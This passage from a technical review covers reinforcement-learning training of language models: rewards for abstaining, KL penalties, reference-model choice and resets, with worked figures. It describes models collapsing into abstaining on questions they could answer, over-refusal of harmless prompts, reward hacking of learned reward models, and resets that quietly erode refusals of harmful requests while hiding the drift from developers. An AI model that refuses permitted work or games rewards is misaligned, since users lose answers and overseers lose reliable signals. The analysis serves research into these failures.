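It is hard to say whether recovery depended on how often a model abstained at the start. Shi and colleagues report that all four models began with an average abstention rate between 0 and 20%, a range too narrow for a good test. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which failed to recover within 200 steps when unanswerable questions made up 10% of the training data, but abstained on about 90% of them when their share rose to 30%. Each training step used one answer to each of 1,024 prompts. If the model abstained on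 1% of unanswerable questions, a step would contain about one rewarded abstention at the 10% share and three at the 30% share. The failure at 10% could therefore have occurred because abstentions were too rare to increase quickly. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and it may have been worse at recognising missing information.

Instruction tuning seems to have made abstention easier to learn. Both instruction-tuned models often reached their final abstention rates within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150.

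### When abstaining pays

A reward can also encourage abstention without labels identifying which questions are unanswerable, but not if a correct answer earns +1 and everything else earns −1. A model that would be right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering and −1 by abstaining, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. With a 10% chance of being right, for example, the model averages −0.8 by answering, compared with −1 by abstaining.

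A three-level reward gives abstention 0 instead. At p = 10%, abstaining now beats answering by 0.8. At p = 70%, answering is worth 0.4, so the model should answer. The break-even point is 50%. More generally, if abstention earns a, it pays when

p < (1 + a)/2

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these rewards using GRPO. If a group contains only two responses, one that abstains and one that is wrong, the two-level reward gives both an advantage of zero, while the three-level reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1.

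The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on factual questions from the CRAG dataset with retrieved documents supplied for each question. Before training, the model abstained on 7.7% of the test questions and answered 43.5% incorrectly. The two-level reward is equivalent to setting a to −1, so all four reward settings fit in one table.

| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
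|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (two-level) | Never | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (three-level) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training started from the same policy each time, so the differences come from the reward. The model abstained more with every increase in the reward for abstaining, as the formula predicts. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-level model answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

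*TIAR* (2026) criticises the three-level reward for fixing the threshold at 50% however difficult the questions are. Its alternative reward for abstaining rises with the share of the model's other attempts at the question that are wrong, from −1 if all are right to +1 if all are wrong. The break-even point is still 50%, where answering and abstaining are both worth 0, but the size of the incentive on either side changes.

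### Rewards that push a model to abstain from everything

The formula describes the best decision for each question separately, but learning to abstain on hard questions can also make a model abstain on easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If answering everything loses reward on average, gradient training can push the model towards abstaining on every question, including those it would usually get right. They prove that this doesn't happen in a model with a separate adjustable score for each question.

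The KL penalty is a weak defence. If v is the log-odds of answering, v₀ its starting value and p the probability of answering, the penalty pulls v back with a force of

β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀)

Suppose the starting policy answers 88% of questions. When the model's answering rate has dropped to 50%, the KL penalty pulls it back toward the starting policy with a force of about 0.5β. At 0.1%, the force is only about 0.009β, although the model has moved much further from the starting policy. The total penalty is also small, since a model that always abstains has a KL divergence of about 2.1 from the starting policy, which at β = 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.02.

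In live tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward led the model to abstain, within ten optimiser steps, on questions it could still solve. This failure can be hard to see in the training curve, because average reward rises towards zero as the model stops giving wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with the ordinary three-level reward and attributes it to the many groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

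GRPO can also change the effect of the developer's chosen penalty. With a penalty of λ = 4.5 for wrong answers, a model should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right. But when only one response in a group answers and the rest abstain, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of the same size whether its reward is +1 or −4.5. Che and colleagues show that the threshold then returns to 50%. They recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

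Their theory assumes a simplified decision to answer or abstain, and they acknowledge that its full version doesn't cover ordinary language models. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that the collapse isn't inevitable. Without retrieved documents, Llama's answers to CRAG questions were wrong slightly more often than right, yet after training with the three-level reward it still answered 55% of the questions.

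One reason may be that accuracy improves during training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, where it was initially right 70% of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 9 for a wrong answer, which requires 90% accuracy to break even, the model almost completely stopped answering in two runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in one run, even though the break-even accuracy of 75% was slightly above its initial accuracy.

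They explain the outcome by whether training raises the model's accuracy before early losses of reward make its attempts too rare. They tested this more thoroughly on logic puzzles, where the model could either risk a detailed proof or take a smaller guaranteed reward for an unchecked claim. With the same rewards, none of the three runs from the original model kept making enough honest attempts, but all three runs from a previously trained version did. The two versions had started out about equally honest, at 94% and 97%, but the trained version's proofs were valid more often, 77% of the time against 66%. A starting policy's skill can therefore affect the result of training even when its rate of declining looks the same.

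### When the documents do not contain the answer

Many assistants answer from retrieved documents and should abstain when those documents are insufficient. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers mostly train search agents with a reward of 1 for matching the known answer and 0 otherwise. This reward has the same flaw as the reward that causes the hallucination tax.

Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, used PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on questions whose relevant documents were sometimes missing. The reward favoured answering when the documents were present and abstaining when they were missing. The table averages the results over four test sets.

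| Model | Abstained when evidence was missing | Abstained although evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 10% |
| PPO | 95% | 36% |
| PPO with an added relevance reward | 90% | 28% |

The starting policy already abstained often enough for training to sample abstentions. But abstention spread to questions with enough evidence, much as refusals of harmful requests spread to harmless ones, and mostly outside the training data. After plain PPO, wrong abstentions rose from 7% to 11% on BeerQA, the dataset used for training, but from 9% to 64% on StrategyQA, whose questions need steps that the documents often leave unstated. The added reward, which favoured reasoning that a ranking model judged more relevant to the question than any single document, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

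*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. When the evidence is insufficient, the model only has to abstain to earn the reward, but when it is sufficient, the model must both decide to answer and get the answer right. Suppose half the questions have enough evidence, the model can't tell which, and it answers those correctly 60% of the time. If a correct answer or a correct abstention earns 1 and anything else earns 0, always abstaining earns 0.5 on average and always answering earns 0.3. The proposed remedy is to add irrelevant documents to answerable questions, so that the model also practises answering when useful evidence is mixed with irrelevant material. Rajapakse and de Rijke's training data already included questions like this, so the remedy may not carry over to new kinds of question.

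*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into stages. Its reward covers whether the model judges the evidence correctly and picks out the relevant parts, and whether it then answers or abstains.

### Planting refusals so that training can sample them

If a model almost never abstains, even a well-designed reward has few abstentions to reinforce. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *RULE*, which studies unlearning: stopping a model from revealing particular information without retraining it from scratch. In one case, the model was meant to refuse all questions about the novelist Stephen King but still answer similar questions about other people, such as J.K. Rowling.

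RULE first uses supervised training to teach the model to refuse questions about a target, such as Stephen King. Zhang and colleagues added this stage because models rarely refuse such questions without it. Reinforcement learning then refines the boundary between refusing and answering, using questions about the target and similar questions about other people. On a target question, a response earns 0.5 for refusing and another 0.5 for naming the target. A group of sampled responses with no refusals can therefore still produce a training signal, but that signal only teaches the model to name the target.

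The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The scores measure how closely the model's answers match the true ones, so a good result is a low score on the target and a high score on related topics.

| Training | Target | Related topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Supervised refusals only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Supervised refusals, then GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| GRPO only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
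| GRPO, with a temporary prompt asking for refusals | 44.2 | 65.5 |

Without the supervised stage, GRPO barely changed what the model revealed. The temporary prompt made refusals appear in the early samples and recovered part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model didn't learn to refuse reliably once the prompt was gone.

The supervised model was also the reference for the KL penalty, so removing the supervised stage probably changed the reference too. But the penalty's weight was only 0.01, so the weaker result more likely came from a lack of refusals to reward. Reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps, and a longer run without the supervised stage might have done better.

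Two experiments from 2026 report starting abstention rates. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct with GRPO, with and without supervised examples of "I don't know". In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, and a correct explanation earned another 0.7.

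| Response | Starting model | GRPO only | Supervised stage, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite: "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions | 6.6% | 78% | 73% |
| Granite: "I don't know" on open-ended maths | 0.03% | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen: "I don't know" on unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen: "I don't know" with a correct explanation | 0.6% | 8.5% | 55% |

In each row, the two trained models received the same reward for abstaining. The supervised stage made little difference when the starting model already abstained on 7–9% of questions, but a large difference when it abstained on less than 1%. At a starting rate of 0.03%, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention.

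The reward had a large effect when there were abstentions to reinforce. On the medical questions, Jha and colleagues moved Granite's abstention rate from 0 to 100% without any supervised stage, just by raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.3. Their test sets had only about 100 questions, but errors of a few points matter little when the change is this large.

Sampling only partly accounts for the missing explanations. About 6% of the starting Qwen model's abstentions came with a correct explanation, so a group of eight abstentions would include at least one correct explanation about 40% of the time. The model could also explain much more often than it did, since with five worked examples in the prompt and no training, it gave a correct explanation on 44% of unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues used a deliberately strict judge during training, which may have left many acceptable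 explanations unrewarded.

Teaching a model to abstain with supervised examples can also do lasting damage. In the maths experiment, these examples taught Granite to say "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong. After GRPO, it solved only 9% of the test problems, compared with 66% after GRPO alone. The reward for abstaining was −0.25, so abstaining should have increased the expected reward only on problems with less than a 37.5% chance of success. The model abstained on many problems it could have solved, and reinforcement learning had not corrected this. Wei and colleagues saw the same risk with supervised training alone. A Llama model that learned to abstain on factual questions beyond its knowledge then abstained on 91% of GSM8K, although it had previously solved 83% of those problems.

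The supervised stage doesn't always increase abstention either. When Jha and colleagues used the same kind of examples for the medical questions, the final abstention rate was 7%, compared with 78% for GRPO alone with the same reward. They blame too many abstentions in the supervised stage, which is puzzling because the final rate was so low.

Apart from that result, the cases are fairly consistent. When the starting policy abstains on several percent of questions, the reward largely determines how often the trained model abstains, and a badly chosen reward can make it abstain almost always or almost never. When the starting rate is a small fraction of a percent, the same reward may have no effect until supervised training or a prompt supplies some examples of abstention. The difficult range is probably in between, around the 0.6% rate at which Qwen gave correct explanations. The number of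 samples and the length of the run should matter most there.

*Mem-π* (2026) comes closest to varying only the initial probability of abstaining. It trains a model to give an agent guidance from past experience, or to produce an abstain token when it has nothing relevant. When the token's initial probability was about 50%, the abstention rate settled within roughly 100 steps. When it was near zero, the rate climbed slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the run that started at 50%.

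## Choosing, moving and resetting the reference model

The starting policy and the reference model are usually the same network, so changing one changes the other, but they affect training differently. The starting policy determines which answers PPO and GRPO sample early in training, while the penalty pulls the model toward the reference throughout. Only the reference appears in the formula for the optimum. In the earlier worked example, the model with the 99% refusal prior has an optimum of 7% compliance at β = 0.5. Giving it a reference that refuses half the time would raise that optimum to 88%.

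A developer can use a different model as the reference, reduce the reference's influence, train without one or replace it partway through training. Most of the evidence on these options comes from tests of general helpfulness, mathematics, code and puzzles, not from tests of refusal.

### How tightly to hold DPO to its reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with different values of β, using each model as its own reference. They scored the tuned models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own to produce a length-adjusted win rate. They also measured how often the tuned model gave the preferred answer in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

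| β | Mistral 7B, score | Mistral 7B, preferred answer more likely | Tulu 2 7B, score | Tulu 2 7B, preferred answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

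At the usual β of 0.1, DPO moved the odds towards the preferred answer in 72% of Mistral's held-out pairs, but the preferred answer ended up more likely than the other in only about half of them. The shift was often too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the same limit. Reference models seldom rank preference pairs well, and a tuned model that stays close to its reference may keep many of the mistakes. Part of the problem is length, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

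A 99% chance of refusing a harmless prompt is a large mistake of this kind in the reference model, because tuning has to shift the odds by a factor of 99 before compliance becomes as likely as refusal.

Weakening the penalty by lowering β improved both models up to a point, then damaged them. When β was small, the probabilities of a few tokens changed by extreme amounts. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so answers grew longer. The penalty applies to whole answers and does little to prevent a large change in one token.

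### Borrowed references and better checkpoints

Liu, Liu and Cohan also replaced the reference with a stronger model. The table gives the best score over all values of β.

| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (own score 20.6) | Llama 3 70B Instruct (own score 34.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2). With the reference from the other family, Tulu 2 performed worse than it had before tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model being trained, but they had no good way to measure the resemblance.

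Some of Mistral's gain may come from imitating the reference model. As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference, and at β = 10 the tuned model already scored 18.7. Its best score was just below the reference's. A developer who borrowed a reference that refuses less could likewise expect the tuned model to refuse less, but it might also pick up the reference's willingness to answer harmful requests.

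*sDPO* (2024) reports a similar comparison, in which a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO worked better as the reference than a much stronger 70-billion-parameter model. Combining references seems to help less. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), six of the seven references tried, each used alone with DPO, beat every method that combined several.

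Most developers take the reference from their own SFT run, so they must choose which checkpoint to use. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, found that this choice substantially affects the final model, and that the usual rule of taking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often fails. This is because SFT rewards imitation, while preference tuning needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones. Their training-free criterion, RewardRank, estimates how well a checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. Checkpoints chosen this way raised the win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms, which would take a win rate of 10% to nearly 17%.

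*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports DPO runs from SFT checkpoints taken at different steps. The benefit of more SFT levelled off after about 150 steps, so a checkpoint well before the end can be good enough. In both experiments the checkpoint was the starting policy as well as the reference, so the results don't separate the effects of the two roles.

A low validation loss shows that a checkpoint reproduces the refusals in its training data, but not whether it gives a helpful answer a higher probability than a refusal when a harmless prompt looks harmful. A developer could measure this before DPO with a few hundred pairs of helpful answers and refusals to such prompts.

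### Why one β cannot suit every prompt

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, proved that the reference keeps its influence in a broad family of losses that includes DPO. At the minimum of such a loss, the odds between two answers are

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = exp(B) · π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)

where B depends on β and on how strongly judges prefer y_w, but not on the reference. Any finite B leaves the reference's odds in the result. Weakening the penalty raises B, and the reference drops out only when B is infinite, at which point the model gives one answer every time.

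If judges favour compliance with a borderline request 73% of the time, and the developer wants the model to comply about that often, the β that DPO needs depends on the reference model. It is about 0.18 if the reference refuses 99% of the time and 1 if the reference refuses half the time. At β ≈ 0.18, a model trained from the second reference would comply 99.6% of the time, and at β = 1, a model trained from the first would comply less than 3% of the time. A training run has one β and many prompts with different priors, so it will overshoot on some and undershoot on others. Hu, Kong and colleagues prove a related result, that if such a loss improves the model on prompts where the reference was poor, it must also move the model away from the ideal on some prompts where the reference was already right.

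EXPO averages probabilities, whereas DPO multiplies odds. In one version of EXPO, the target for a pair is λ times the reference's preference plus (1 − λ) times the judges' preference. With λ = 0.2, the two references above lead to 59% and 68% compliance, while DPO at β = 0.5 leads to 7% and 88%. Averaging therefore limits how much a strong refusal prior can reduce compliance. In a test on a Llama 3 model, this version scored 20.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 16.7.

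The proof does not hold when judges always prefer the same answer. Many datasets look like this because they have only one label per pair. B is then infinite at every β, and the reference matters only because training stops early and other constraints apply. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) showed that such constraints also break the equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In an example with three possible answers, the two methods learned increasingly different policies as weight decay, which penalises large weights, increased.

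### Training without a reference, or with a moving one

Deleting π_ref from the DPO loss leaves

L = −E[ log σ( β · log π_θ(y_w|x) − β · log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

Without a reference model, the loss depends on the actual odds rather than on how far they have moved. With β = 1 and compliance as the preferred response, a model that refuses the prompt 99% of the time starts with a loss of 4.6, and one that refuses it 1% of the time starts at 0.01. The gradient's weight is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, whereas DPO starts both at 0.5. Training without a reference therefore concentrates on the prompts where the prior is wrong, which makes it attractive for reducing over-refusal.

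But training without a reference model also removes a useful restraint. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way, it scored 12.8, against 16.3 for DPO at its best β, and its answers were twice as long as DPO's. Practical methods without a reference model add some other restraint. ORPO adds a supervised term for the preferred answers, and SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. ORPO had looked better than DPO in earlier work, but it scored 14.7, lower than DPO once Liu and colleagues had tuned DPO's β.

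Another option is to keep a reference but update it. sDPO trains on the preference data in portions and uses the better-aligned model from each step as the reference for the next. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which also found that updating the reference during training improved DPO.

Replacing the reference with the current model restarts the pressure on pairs the model has already learned. Suppose training has moved the log-odds of a pair of long answers by 50 toward the preferred answer. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007. Resetting the reference returns it to 0.5, about 75 times higher. This is useful if the pair compares a helpful answer with an unwanted refusal. If the pair contains two similar refusals, like most of those in Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reset renews the push that made their models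 refuse less.

### What repeated resets add up to

In reinforcement learning, a reference reset replaces π_ref with a recent copy of the model being trained. The idea predates language-model tuning. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that the reference in classical PPO was typically the previous version of the policy, and that anchoring to the original SFT model became standard only with preference tuning.

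Suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the reset. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β), where π_0 is the original reference. The second starts from π_1 as its reference and gives π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β), which is π_0 · exp(2r/β). After k rounds,

π_k ∝ π_0 · exp(k·r/β)

This is the optimum of a single round at β/k. The table uses the prompt with a 99% refusal prior and a reward gap of 1, and β is fixed at 0.5.

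| Complete rounds | Equivalent β in a single round | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.167 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 99.6% |

Resets therefore loosen the anchor in steps. A reset doesn't change the model itself, so it can't give probability to an answer that had none, and an all-refusal group is exactly as likely immediately after the reset as before. A larger group would make this less likely. A reset does remove the penalty's backward pull in all-refusal groups, because the current compliance rate becomes the new anchor. For GRPO, resets are only approximately equivalent to a lower β, since the effective strength of the penalty changes during training.

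In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference after each iteration worked better than keeping the original reference and using β/i in iteration i, although both have the same optimum if every iteration converges. The declining β still worked notably better than a fixed one. Starting with a smaller β was also worse than resets. The researchers' explanation is that a learned reward model is accurate only for some answers, so it helps to have a recent reference that keeps the policy near the good answers it has just found. With only a weak pull towards a distant reference, the policy can drift to answers that the reward model overrates.

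### ProRL

NVIDIA made resetting the reference model well known with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reasoning is that runs stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the same reason and describes a full run.

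NVIDIA started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason step by step, and trained it with a version of GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team usually sampled 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 1.2. The KL penalty had a β of only 0.0001, but the team found that keeping the penalty helped stabilise training and stop the model's answers from becoming too uniform. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team did a "hard reset", replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's running averages.

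Training consisted of eight runs. The first became unstable, and its validation scores fell. After a hard reset, the second continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. Later runs added instruction-following data, a penalty for answers that failed to end properly, more samples per problem and finally a longer context. Compared with the starting model, accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code, 25.1% on science and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

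It is hard to tell how much of this came from resetting the reference. The change from the first run to the second gives the cleanest comparison, but it is only a before-and-after comparison, and that change introduced a new reference and cleared the optimiser at the same time. The later resets often coincided with other changes.

The penalty is also so small that a permanent pull towards the starting policy is unlikely to be the whole reason that training stalled. The survey gives the penalty's contribution to the gradient for each sampled token as β · (π_ref/π_θ − 1). With β at 0.0001, this lies between −0.0001 and 0 for a token that training has made more likely, while a typical advantage has a size of about 1. The penalty can match an advantage of 1 only if the reference gives a token about 10,000 times the probability that the model does. Sampling a few such tokens could produce sudden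 spikes in the measured divergence. A small steady pull might also matter late in a run, when the pushes from the reward mostly cancel out, but at this β the optimum hardly depends on the reference.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version that ran for more than 3,000 steps. It reset the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or earlier if the divergence spiked or validation stalled, but did not reset the optimiser's state. Scores kept improving, which suggests that resetting the optimiser isn't essential.

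### Losing the best answer on the way

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), a theoretical paper, gives resets a different purpose. It measures a model's coverage by the average number of samples the model needs to produce a best answer. If the model complies with a prompt 1% of the time and only compliance counts as best, that number is 100.

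Ordinary policy gradient training can provably ruin good coverage. In one example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and training uses exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part. The average reward rises at every step, yet the best answer becomes exponentially rare, and training then stalls for an exponentially long time before that answer recovers. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to let the model get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the best answer has almost disappeared.

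The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with hedged answers. In the earlier example, a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, hedges 0.9% and answers fully 0.1%, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. Under exact gradient ascent, the probability of a full answer rises to about 0.65% by the time half the responses are hedged. It then declines because hedging is now common and grows faster. The probability is about 0.14% when refusals are down to 1%, and about 0.05% when they reach 0.1%. Over this decline, the chance that a group of 64 responses contains a full answer falls from about a third to 3%, while the average reward keeps rising.

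Finishing each round before resetting the reference avoids this. Each round multiplies the best answer's probability by a larger factor than any other answer's, so its share can only grow. At β = 0.5, the full answer reaches 4% after two rounds, 32% after four and 55% after six. Huang and colleagues recommend strong regularisation to a reference that moves often, which makes each round easy to solve. They prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets reach near-optimal policies, and that the work required depends on the starting model's coverage. The proofs cover models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features.

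NVIDIA's runs don't test this theory well, because a β of 0.0001 is far from strong regularization. Even where the guarantee holds, training still depends on the starting policy. A model that complies once in 22,000 attempts has a coverage number of 22,000, and the amount of training needed rises with that number.

### The dispute over the invisible leash

Researchers disagree about whether long reinforcement learning runs take a model beyond what its starting policy could do. ProRL is the main test case, and the evidence again comes from reasoning problems. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave each model thousands of attempts at a question, before and after training, and recorded whether it ever answered correctly. Three of these researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed ProRL, so the two sides overlap.

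They describe the counts as numbers of correct answers. The totals match the number of questions in the mathematics tests, so the counts seem to be of questions that a model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
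| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although all became more accurate on a single attempt. ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition within 8,192 attempts, and the trained model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. Chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

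The ProRL models had the most losses and the most gains, as one would expect if resets let a model move further from its starting policy. But they were also the smallest models in the table, and their training was unusually long, so the comparison doesn't show that resets caused the difference.

NVIDIA is more optimistic about the same family of models. It reports high success rates on some tasks where the starting model always failed, and less overlap between the trained model's wording and its pretraining data. Wu and colleagues agree that some of the gains are real, for example on a graph-colouring puzzle. But they found that the starting model predicted the answers to the newly solved questions almost as well as the trained model did, which suggests that training had amplified very rare answers. New wording is weak evidence either way, because a model can rephrase a solution it already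 had.

Many of these cases depend on the number of attempts. If the starting model solves a question once in 2,000 attempts and training raises this to 5%, then with 1,024 attempts there is a 60% chance that the starting model never succeeds and the question counts as a discovery. With 8,192 attempts, that chance is under 2%. More attempts also reduce the losses, because the trained model is more likely to produce a solution that has become very rare. Every answer has some probability, so with unlimited attempts nothing would count as gained or lost. Wu and colleagues used between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the test.

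Training draws far fewer samples per problem. If NVIDIA's batch size of 256 refers to the number of problems, 2,000 steps would sample each problem roughly 60 times. An answer with a probability of one in 2,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in 60 samples. Large gains on problems where correct answers are this rare must then come mostly from what the model learned on other problems. Wu and colleagues can therefore be right that training rarely creates new solutions, while NVIDIA is right that it makes some solutions common that were practically unreachable before.

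For refusals, the number of attempts to consider depends on who is asking. Someone with a harmless question asks once or twice, so raising compliance from 0.05% to 50% makes a huge difference to them, even if a strict test would count the answer as already available before training. An attacker can ask thousands of times. If training cuts compliance with a harmful request from 1% to 0.01%, the model will appear to always refuse in a normal test, but an attacker who makes 8,192 independent attempts would still have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

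### What resets could do to refusals

None of these reset experiments measured refusals, so the likely effects have to be inferred from the mechanisms. Resets are most promising for over-refusal on training prompts where the model is rewarded for answering. If β is large enough to hold compliance down and the model sometimes complies, resets should let compliance rise, as in the table of complete rounds. A reset changes little if β is already tiny, because the pull toward the reference model is already weak, and it doesn't help if the model practically never complies.

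Resetting the reference can erode refusals that the developer wants to keep. Suppose a run includes harmful prompts only to anchor the model's behaviour on them, with a KL penalty but no reward for refusing. The model initially refuses them 95% of the time, and learning on other prompts pushes it towards complying until the penalty balances the push. If that happens when the log-odds of refusing have fallen by 1, the refusal rate is 87%. With a fixed reference, it stays there. If a reset makes 87% the new anchor, the same push lowers the rate to 72%, and after another reset to 49%.

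Whether resets would weaken the protection of refusals depends on the prompts in the run. They could hardly have done so in Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, because the penalty applied only to answers about arithmetic. Resets matter more when the training mixture contains harmful prompts and the penalty is strong enough to protect refusals on them.

A reset can also hide the drift, because the measured divergence returns to zero each time. A developer who watches only that number could conclude that the model has stayed close to where it started. NVIDIA used validation scores on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and a puzzle to decide when to reset, and a falling refusal rate would not have affected any of those scores. A developer could detect the drift by comparing refusal rates with those of the starting policy, and could also keep the original reference for harmful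 prompts while resetting it for the rest.

A direct test would need three runs from the same starting policy: one with a fixed reference, one with resets, and one with a fixed reference and β reduced to give the same optimum as the resets. Each would include harmless prompts the model over-refuses and harmful ones it should refuse. If the last two runs ended with similar refusal rates, resets would just be a gradual way of lowering β. If the run with resets answered more of the harmless prompts and still refused more of the harmful ones than the run with reduced β, the advantage found with learned reward models would extend to refusals.

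## Changing the starting policy before reinforcement learning

Resetting the reference doesn't change which answers the model gives. If the answers a developer wants never turn up in the samples, the model has to change before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic used the supervised stage of Constitutional AI to do this. Developers can also change the model earlier, in midtraining. The evidence on supervised training comes from code, mathematics and customer support, and most of the evidence on midtraining comes from questions about how an AI should behave. Only a little of this evidence measures refusals.

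### When more supervised training makes GRPO worse

Developers often save several SFT checkpoints and start GRPO from the one that scores highest. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this practice on two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They fine-tuned both on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved checkpoints after 1 to 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each checkpoint for the same 400 steps of GRPO on new problems, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. An answer earned a reward only if its code passed every test.

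The main measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a problem succeeds. Aphale and Liu also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. The table gives averages over three runs.

| SFT epochs | Qwen, entropy before GRPO | Qwen, single attempts solved before GRPO | Qwen, best pass@10 during GRPO | DeepSeek, single attempts solved before GRPO | DeepSeek, best pass@10 during GRPO |
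|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

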